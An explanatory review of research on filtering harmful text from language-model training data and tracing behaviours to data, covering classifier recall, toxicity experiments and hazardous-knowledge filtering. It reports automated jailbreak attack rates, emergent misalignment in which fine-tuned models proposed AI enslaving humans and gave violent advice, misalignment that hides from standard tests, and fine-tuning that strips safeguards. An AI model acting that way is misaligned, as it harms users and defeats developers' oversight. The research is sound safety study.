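# Tracing harmful chatbot behaviour to the training data that filters leave behind

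## What data cleaning leaves behind, and what it means to trace a behaviour to data

Training data filtering means removing unwanted text from the material that a language model learns from. Chatbot companies use it to remove abuse, weapons instructions and other text that they do not want a model to repeat. Training data attribution means starting with something a trained model does and looking for the training examples responsible. Developers need attribution most when they find a chatbot doing something harmful, remove the text that looks like the source, train the model again, and still see the same behaviour.

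Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, filtered Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 examples for turning a raw language model into an assistant. A language model graded every example for safety, and the researchers deleted the worst-scoring fifth. They trained Qwen 3 1.7B, a small open model, on the rest, then attacked it with a program that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack worked on 47.3% of requests, compared with 47.7% after training on the full set. Others report similar problems with filtering. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists seven hypotheses for why it fails, and Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that deleting the suspected examples had very little effect on most of the behaviours they studied in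 an open model called OLMo.

### Training stages and their filters

Developers train a chatbot in stages, each with its own data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its OLMo models, so the amount of data in each stage is known. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which teaches the model to predict general text. Midtraining follows, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in this data, so the model learns from assistant-like text well before anyone trains it to be an assistant. After midtraining, another 50 or 100 billion tokens are used to extend the length of text the model can handle.

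Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favour answers like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

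Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so pretraining filters are automatic and fairly crude. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers use word lists, website blocklists, classifiers for toxic language, and quality filters that discard pages too unlike Wikipedia or other approved sources. They also found that most developers no longer release their filtering scripts or results. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for harm in the GPT-4 and Claude reports that they checked.

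Post-training uses less data, and developers can filter it more strictly. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, researchers gave a model prompts that tempted it to misbehave and kept only the answers in which it declined. For DPO data, a developer can delete a pair or swap its labels, and Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* tests both on 30,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning leaves less to filter in advance because the answers do not exist until training begins, but a developer can change the prompts or the grader.

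### The arithmetic of a good filter

A classifier filter scores each document for harm and removes those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Its recall is the share of harmful documents that it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are actually harmful.

Even a respectable classifier can leave many harmful documents in the training data and remove many harmless ones. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 1%, or 10 million, are harmful. A filter with 95% recall removes 9.5 million of the harmful documents and leaves 500,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, it removes 9.9 million of those, so its precision is 9.5 million out of 19.4 million, or about 49%.

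Lowering the threshold catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless text, the filter would miss 100,000 harmful documents and remove 49.5 million harmless ones, and precision would drop to about 17%. Recall is also hard to measure because it depends on how many harmful documents the filter missed, and at the original setting these make up only about one in 2,000 of the cleaned corpus. Someone reading a random sample would need to read about 100,000 documents to find 50 harmful ones.

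Stricter filtering can also make a model easier to attack. Reddy and colleagues varied how much their safety judge removed before they trained another small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Attack success was 38% with no filtering, 35% with the worst-scoring tenth removed, 39% with a fifth removed and 43% with two fifths removed. The initial drop is within the noise, but the later rise of eight points is harder to dismiss. They think the judge ran out of harmful examples and began to remove ones that support safety. This seems plausible, because the judge removed a third or more of the examples in two subsets built around harmful requests, where the answer may well be a refusal that the developer wants the model to learn.

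### What counts as a cause

A set of training examples is a cause of a behaviour if the behaviour would weaken once the developer removed the set and retrained. Finding examples that resemble the behaviour therefore doesn't show that they caused it, because that depends on how a model trained without them would behave. Let B(D) be how often a model shows the behaviour after training on data D. The effect of a subset S is then B(D) − B(D without S), and an experiment that measures this difference is called a filtering ablation. Retraining once for every example in a large corpus is infeasible, so researchers rely on estimates that need less compute, such as influence functions, which use gradients to approximate the same difference.

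Finding training text that resembles a model's output is a poor substitute for removing that text and retraining the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on Wikipedia and tested them on 3,221 facts that the corpus supports, such as the capital of Poland. The model trained on the full corpus answered about 660 correctly. For those facts, the researchers then deleted every sentence they could find that named both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that named only one, and trained a new model. It got 261 of the facts wrong but still answered about 400 correctly without the sentences that had seemed to teach them. This may be partly because the search missed unusual phrasings and because the test was multiple choice, which allows correct guesses. But the influence scores, which estimate how much each training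 sentence affected an answer, also suggested that models learn facts partly from sentences that don't state them. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, only 19% named both parts and 66% named just one. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, had already found a similar result at a larger scale. Plain text search was better than their best influence method at finding passages that state a fact, but passages that don't state it could still affect the model's answer.

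The same gap appears with harmful text. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and compared WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, with influence scores as ways of choosing which examples to delete. Given one bad and one good example at random, WildGuard ranked the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, and influence scores did so 92% of the time. Filtering with influence scores nevertheless reduced the behaviour at least as well, so identifying bad examples is evidently different from identifying the ones that cause the behaviour.

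A drop in attack success after removing data proves little by itself either. Deleting a fifth of a dataset also shortens training and shifts the balance of topics, and two runs on identical data can differ by chance. An ablation therefore needs a control run that removes the same number of examples at random. Reddy and colleagues included one. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, attack success fell from 11.7% to 8.7% after the judge's filtering and to 9.7% after random removal, so the judge's choice of examples accounts for only one percentage point, about the size of the noise. Selection by gradients, the researchers' own method, lowered it to 7.0%. The control can also show that a filter worked better than it first appears. On the Qwen model from the opening example, the judge's filtering did not improve on the unfiltered model, but random removal raised attack success to 52.0%, so the judge still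 did better than chance.

Google DeepMind points out that if any large enough portion of the data produces a behaviour, an ablation that deletes a small part will show no effect, even though every example contributes. The bad-advice experiments look a lot like this. A model that Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice gave harmful or malicious answers to other questions about 45% of the time, and deleting a random 20% of the data barely changed that. Training on a random 5% gave roughly the same rate. It mattered somewhat which examples were deleted, since the rate was about 40% without the most influential fifth and almost 55% without the least influential fifth. When an ablation finds no effect, then, the deleted examples may not have contributed to the behaviour, or the remaining data may have been enough to produce it without them.

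### Why a behaviour might survive

The simplest explanation is that the filter missed examples. In the worked example above, half a million harmful documents remain, and they are the ones that were hardest for the classifier to recognise. Google DeepMind describes a version of this for SFT, in which answers that each show a trait too mildly for any grader to flag together produce a stronger form of it in tests. If missed examples are the cause, a better filter should help.

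Rathi and Radford (2026) warn in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models which learn efficiently might pick up a behaviour from just a few mislabelled examples. In that case, improving a filter's recall from 95% to 99% could make no visible difference. The 5% of bad career advice that produced the full effect was only about 300 examples, although those 300 were the whole fine-tuning set, with no harmless data mixed in.

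A harmful behaviour can also generalise from training data that does not resemble it. The best-known demonstration is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. Some of these answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. Control models trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with requests explaining that it was for teaching, did not show the effect.

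None of those 6,000 examples contains anything a toxicity filter is designed to flag. A scanner for security holes would flag them, but only a developer who already suspected insecure code would think of running one. The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, while correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. The 20% figure should not be generalised too far, however. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that such rates depend on the handful of questions asked, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad score. They regard the reason for such broad generalisation as an open question.

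Partial cleaning can make emergent misalignment harder to detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. Some of the effect remained with only 5% insecure code. Even 5% is about a hundred times the harmful share left in the worked example, so these results are not a forecast for pretraining. They do show that a retrained model can pass the usual test and still have the behaviour. The teaching control fails in the same way. After training on that control's data, GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, showed significant misalignment when prompts contained cues from the data.

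Filtering SFT data does not help if the behaviour comes from the pretraining prior, which is what a model falls back on where post-training gave no clear guidance. For example, thousands of polite conversations about homework and recipes may leave open how an assistant should act when someone threatens to switch it off. The model then draws on what pretraining taught it about such scenes. Google DeepMind observes that deleting SFT examples does not fill this kind of gap. Adding examples that cover the situation or changing the pretraining text might.

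Finally, a reward signal may have taught the behaviour, in which case there may be no document to find. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate answers. The model saw no bad answers written by anyone else, only a score for each of its own, but it still became broadly misaligned, more so in a version without safety training. A developer in that position has to fix the grader. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial chatbots, but the experiments in Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* suggest that most of Gemini's safety-related traits come from pretraining and SFT together, not from reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and does not extend the claim to other model families.

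## Toxic language: what classifiers miss and what removing it achieves

The filter in the worked example caught 95% of harmful documents, but classifiers for toxic language usually catch fewer in tests on real web pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) count a page as toxic if it promotes any of five kinds of harm, from hate to self-harm. They label a page "topical" if it only discusses one of these subjects, as an article on suicide prevention does, and they want a filter to keep it. HateBERT, an off-the-shelf model for detecting hate speech, caught 29% of the toxic pages in their test set. The test is a little unfair to HateBERT because it also covers pornography, fraud and self-harm. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on their own examples, it caught 78%.

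Their best classifier, HarmFormer, reads longer stretches of a page and caught 81%. Its recall varies a great deal with the type of harm.

| Type of harm | HarmFormer: precision | HarmFormer: recall | GPT-4o's recall against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% | 61% |
| Ideological harm, such as disinformation | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 75% | 77% |
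| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| Any toxic content | 88% | 81% | 79% |

HarmFormer misses more than half of the hateful and violent pages, which are what most people mean by toxic language. Many of its false alarms are pages that only report a hateful or violent act.

### Recall against another model's labels

The first two columns of figures show how well HarmFormer's labels match those GPT-4o produced from a detailed prompt. GPT-4o also labelled the pages HarmFormer was trained on. If GPT-4o misses some form of coded racism, HarmFormer learns to miss it too, and the test doesn't count this as an error.

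The last column gives some idea of the size of the problem. Two human experts labelled 491 pages, and GPT-4o found 79% of those they considered toxic. If HarmFormer finds 81% of what GPT-4o finds, it may catch only about 64% of what the experts would flag, and about 27% for hate and violence. These figures are rough because the two test sets differ and HarmFormer presumably catches some pages that GPT-4o misses. On a separate OpenAI test set of 1,680 short texts, whose labels did not come from this prompt, HarmFormer's recall was 84%, but its precision was only 64%. The expert check is also incomplete, because GPT-4o selected the candidate pages from a million web pages, and a harmful page that it classified as harmless had little chance of reaching the experts.

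Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer trained on comments from online forums, found 51% of the toxic pages in the same set of 491. This matters because much of the research on toxic training data uses Perspective to judge what models write.

Filtered corpora still contain toxic text. GPT-4o labelled 4.1% of pages in the raw web archive Common Crawl as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two popular training sets made from it. Sexual content was much rarer in C4 than in Common Crawl (0.5% versus 2.2%), but hate and violence were slightly more common (0.3% versus 0.2%).

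Running two classifiers and keeping the higher score can raise recall. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) did this, scoring documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (hate speech, threats or instructions for serious crimes). A small classifier caught 77% of the documents that deserved at least a 1, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, caught 89%. Together they caught 95%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss about 2.4% of harmful documents. They missed 4.6%, so the two classifiers tend to fail on the same texts.

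The pair gave a score of at least 3 to only 75% of the documents that deserved one. Many of the rest presumably still scored 1 or 2, which would be enough to keep them out of a strictly safe training set. The existing tools did far worse. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, caught 10% of documents at the lower threshold and 26% at the higher one, and profanity-check, which detects swear words, caught 3% and 9%. The labels again came from a model, GPT-4o-mini, so these figures also leave out any toxic text that both it and the classifiers miss.

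The pair had high recall but often flagged documents that GPT-4o-mini rated completely safe. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tried and rejected, gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses because it mentioned radiation from the sun.

### Which harms and which people a filter removes

Choosing a filter also means choosing which kind of harm to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over sentences and documents from Common Crawl that mention real people. The word list used for the original C4 mostly matched sexual terms. A second list, from HateBase, mostly matched words about race and slurs against women, but one of its five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to". The classifiers also differed. The one the Allen Institute used for Dolma, the training set of its first OLMo models, flagged 2,649 sentences, and profanity-check also flagged only 36% of those.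 Perspective, with a strict threshold, flagged 459.

Four of the five filters aimed at harm removed mentions of Western women at the highest rate, and the fifth removed mentions of women from formerly colonised countries or minorities at the highest rate. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this gap comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women. The gap was tiny with Perspective, which removed 0.13% of mentions of Western women and 0.11% of mentions of Western men. Nobody labelled these sentences by hand, so the comparison can't show which filter was right.

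Quality filters are a poor substitute for harm filters. One that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. Harmful text therefore made up a slightly larger share of the remaining data than of the original.

### What early filtering experiments found

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. To test whether removing toxic text improves a model, they removed documents that Perspective scored above various thresholds. The strictest filter discarded 39% of C4.

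Stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it, even after the researchers fine-tuned them for that task. Question-answering performance also fell, by about 2.7% on average with the strictest filter. The reverse filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, produced the models that recognised toxicity best and slightly improved question answering. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognise toxic text and deal with toxic output after pretraining.

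They acknowledge that the loss in question answering could come from having less data. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of their quality filters removed more than half of C4 and performance still rose a little. Quality filtering also made models write more toxic text. This fits the finding that quality filters leave most harmful sentences in place, but that finding doesn't explain why removing the highest-quality documents had the same effect. Perspective both selected the documents to remove and scored the output, so the experiment mainly measures the kind of toxicity that Perspective recognises.

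*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the control that these experiments lack. In its small training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them all significantly reduced the trained model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less. So in this small setting, the extra reduction in bias came from removing toxic text specifically. However, bias is different from abusive output, and these models were not trained to be assistants.

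### Adding 4chan to the training data

Few people now use a model straight after pretraining, so developers need to know how toxic it is after the usual attempts to correct its behaviour. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and obscene posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two models trained at each level. Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, no model lost ordinary text to make room for 4chan.

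They then tried four ways of reducing toxicity. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful output. The second and third were supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both using general-purpose assistant data. The fourth was steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it writes but leaves its weights alone. They used a probe to find a direction in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activations towards the harmless side. They did this in 30 of the model's attention heads (the parts that move information between words) at three strengths.

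The table compares the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Perspective scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic completions. The loss columns show how badly each model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the intervention damaged the model.

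| Intervention | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
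| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

With no intervention, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the model trained without 4chan. After any of the interventions, it is less toxic. The difference is only about two points after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it is 11 points on ToxiGen and almost 17 on RealToxicityPrompts. DPO hardly changed the model trained without 4chan, so nearly all of that gap comes from the 4chan model's larger improvement.

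Steering at the same strength does more damage to the 4chan model, so although the steering results look the most impressive, it is fairer to compare rows with similar loss. Medium steering gives the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, close to the other model's 2.88 under strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is clearer under weak steering, where it scores 20.1 on RealToxicityPrompts with a loss of 2.65. The other model reaches about the same score only with medium steering and a loss of 2.72.

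Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% did not help further. After DPO, toxicity was about the same at 15% as at 10%, and it rose again at 20%. Steering also worked best at 10%. The researchers describe 25% as deliberately excessive and advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

They also ran the kind of automated attack that Reddy and colleagues used. Without steering, it worked on 80% of harmful requests to the model trained without 4chan and 82% of requests to the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these figures to 46% and 38.5%. The difference between the models under strong steering is 15 of the 200 requests, which could be chance, and strong steering had also damaged the 10% model more.

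### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues think that a model represents a concept more cleanly if it sees the concept more often. A model has to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, informal speech, suppressing toxicity also disrupts informal speech. They measure the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

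E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the unit vector for concept i. An entanglement of 0 means that v(i) is perpendicular to all the other concept vectors, and 1 means that it points in the same direction as one of them or in the opposite direction.

The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable, since no arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can bring the largest overlap below 0.43. When they made one group of patterns rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. As they added more examples of them, the entanglement fell towards the other patterns' average of about 0.8.

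For OLMo-1B the evidence is less direct. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to tell toxic from harmless statements, and compared the model trained without 4chan data with the one trained on 25% 4chan data. The probes on the 4chan model were more accurate by about one percentage point on average, and more heads had very accurate probes. Steering acts on the heads with the most accurate probes. But higher accuracy shows only that toxicity is easier to detect, not that its direction overlaps less with others, which the researchers did not measure in OLMo. They also made the comparison at 25%, where steering already worked less well than at 10%. A cleaner direction may therefore explain part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it.

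### How far the 4chan result applies

These are small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of OLMo 3's training data. They score 31% to 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, so the test could easily miss damage that would matter in a stronger model.

All the added text also came from one extreme source, 4chan. Its posts have a recognisable style, which a model could learn to represent separately from ordinary writing. DPO or steering might then suppress the whole style. Harmful text scattered across news sites, forums and blogs may not be as easy to separate. Perspective makes this harder to check because it detects insults, profanity and threats, so a model that stopped sounding like 4chan but expressed the same prejudice politely could still score well.

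The baseline also contained toxic text. Mendu and colleagues estimate that about 2% of C4 is toxic, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot more. It does not show what would happen if a developer removed the last 2%. The finding also does not carry over to dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out that, in that case, refusal training only requires a model to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

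### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini and colleagues also found that filtering alone did not help, but they responded by changing the harmful text. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of a web-based corpus. Each model then had ordinary assistant training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by a short round of training on school mathematics. The mathematics contains nothing harmful, but training on it is known to weaken refusals. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

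The model trained on the unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Training only on the safest documents, those with a safety score of 0, raised this to 43.8%. Adding rewritten versions of documents with scores of 1 to 3 lowered it to 33.6%. These versions keep the facts but explain why the material is harmful. One turns the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The team also turned the worst documents, with scores of 4 and 5, into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. Adding these lowered compliance to 25.1%, and adding articles on the ethics of those refusals lowered it to 20.0%.

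They then inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the tag. This lowered compliance to about 8%. Compliance was about 30% when they introduced the tag only during assistant training.

The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is much larger than the rise after filtering, and more convincing. The five-point rise may be partly chance, and no control removed the same amount of text at random. The combined classifier also wrongly flagged many harmless documents, so the "safe" set lost a good deal of ordinary text too. Training only on safe text barely changed the average benchmark score (42.7%, against 42.8% for unfiltered data), although Maini and colleagues warn that it risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. The improvements also have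 more than one possible cause. The new documents include thousands of refusals, so part of what the researchers call safer pretraining is refusal training at an earlier stage.

Rewriting has had mixed results elsewhere. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) rewrote 4chan posts until Perspective rated them less toxic than conversations written by Gemini, though a cleaner dataset does not guarantee a better-behaved model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) trained GPT2-XL, an old and fairly small model, on a rewritten corpus, which reduced the model's probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, however, rewriting toxic sentences reduced bias much less than deleting them, possibly because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead uses influence scores to choose which words to suppress during training.

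### Follow-up experiments in 2026

The closest follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same group. The team trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten texts and refusals from the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. The model that never received them saw only text that the classifier considered safe. Before any assistant training, it was the least safe of the four when it generated text in the usual way. Starting after 20% or 60% worked best, and after the mathematics training 20% was best. Safe text alone was therefore again not enough, but the team reused its own data and model design, so this is not an independent replication.

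Sam and colleagues also found evidence that toxic data gives a model a cleaner internal direction. Their probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen the tagged harmful text from the start of training. Those models were also the safest when the search procedure used the tag to avoid harmful continuations, but not in ordinary use. Similarly, in the 4chan result, the model with the better probes was more toxic until someone intervened. A clean internal direction seems to help mainly when a developer uses it to control the output.

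*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) suggests that even a small amount of text late in pretraining can change the effects of later training. The researchers ended pretraining with 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety-related text, then applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. DPO weakened refusals in both models, but less in the one trained on safety text. Refusals fell by 35.7 points instead of 51.2 on one set of harmful prompts, and by 7.2 instead of 11.8 on another. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text gave most of the benefit.

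Image generators are a looser comparison. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), models still produced unsafe pictures after training only on pictures that the filter classified as safe, even when four separate judges had to approve every picture. Replacing the component that interprets the user's words with a safer version lowered the rate of unsafe output to 9.6%, so part of the problem probably came from that component rather than the training pictures. Fine-tuning on only safe pictures then raised the rate in every version of the experiment.

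### Filtering or post-training

The case for dealing with toxic language after pretraining is fairly strong. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, assistant training with refusals brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero for every model, whatever its pretraining data. The models differed again only after the mathematics training, which nearly quadrupled compliance in the model with ordinary pretraining and raised it only slightly in the one with the full set of changes. A company that keeps control of its chatbot can test it after each round of training and, if needed, retrain it to refuse. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this for other people's versions, so it has more reason to change the pretraining data.

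Developers can also combine filtering with safety training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data of a new language model, then training a separate version for safety and merging its behaviour into the final model. The team plans to add filters for individual harms. If HarmFormer's results are a guide, hate and violence will be the hardest to catch.

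## Hazardous knowledge: where filtering lasts

Removing toxic text from pretraining data did little for models that later had assistant training, but removing a body of facts seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

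They tested dangerous knowledge indirectly, mainly with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about related but harmless biology.

### Removing a subject from the training data

Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining, which included more science and more instructions. The filter had two stages. The first passed any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the subject. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this stage. In the second, a classifier selected which of the remaining documents to delete.

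The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. A "weak" version used the classifier in midtraining only, and deleted 5.0% of the documents there. Even with the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

In a test that included web pages, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the real corpus was probably much lower. With a stricter cut-off, the two stages together flagged only 0.9% of pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share, only about one in nine documents the strong filter deleted was on the target subject, and about 80,000 relevant documents stayed in the corpus. This rough estimate suggests that the models ended up with little knowledge of the subject even though the filter was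 imperfect.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, without easily guessed questions | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, with each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. The researchers dropped the easily guessed questions because three other models could answer about a third of WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, more than the filtered model's 40%. In the second version of the test, the model never sees the four options side by side, so it has fewer clues. The filtered model did no better than chance on that version.

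Even without filtering, the model learned only a modest amount about the subject, so the filter had little to prevent. These results can't show how well filtering would work on a much more capable model.

### Trying to teach it back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue training it. This usually defeats safeguards the developer added in post-training, often within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards.

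One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes text on a harmful subject. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid it. The same training did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the harmful subject, which matters because many companies fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

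This is a serious limit for a chatbot that can search the web. But the researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the chatbot. A company could also use this limit by connecting a filtered model to a database restricted to trusted users.

### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues ask why filtering gives lasting protection against scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They hypothesize that precise facts come from a small part of the training data, so a model that isn't trained on that part can't state them. A tendency, such as being rude or agreeing to whatever a user asks, needs no precise information. A model can learn the words for an insult from harmless text, and it agrees to harmful and harmless requests in much the same words.

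If they are right, the view that a model must see harmful text to learn to avoid it holds only for tendencies. That would reconcile their results with the 4chan experiment and with Maini and colleagues' results for filtering alone.

They tested the hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, then graded their answers to 250 new requests. On average, the filtered model and its variants with added safeguards were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones. They were much easier to attack with a prompt that contained several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked on both.

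The result fits the hypothesis, but the biology models used for comparison also differ in size, corpus, filter and form of attack. Poor recall is not an obvious alternative explanation, because Maini and colleagues' combined classifier did well in its own test. A more convincing experiment would train two models on the same corpus, one with a subject removed and the other with a tendency removed, and attack both in the same way.

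*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The researchers gave several models the same training to refuse medical questions and answer others. A model that had never seen medical words then refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. But a model trained without whole medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering can therefore make refusals easier or harder to teach, depending on the method.

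The researchers also expect filtering to work on text that encourages AI systems to misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis gives some reason to doubt this, because such text may affect a model's tendencies more than its knowledge.

A harmful answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, often requires a chatbot to have both the willingness to help and the necessary knowledge. Filtering can remove the knowledge but leave the willingness, so the chatbot still answers but gets it wrong. In the medical experiment, some filtered models wrote fluent answers that were completely false. Such answers would be a failure for a public health chatbot but might be acceptable for a weapons question.

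### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about farming may contain one sentence on disease, and a document filter has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens and tried two ways of filtering out the medical ones. Loss masking leaves these tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

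The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to ability in biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both gaps widened as the models grew.

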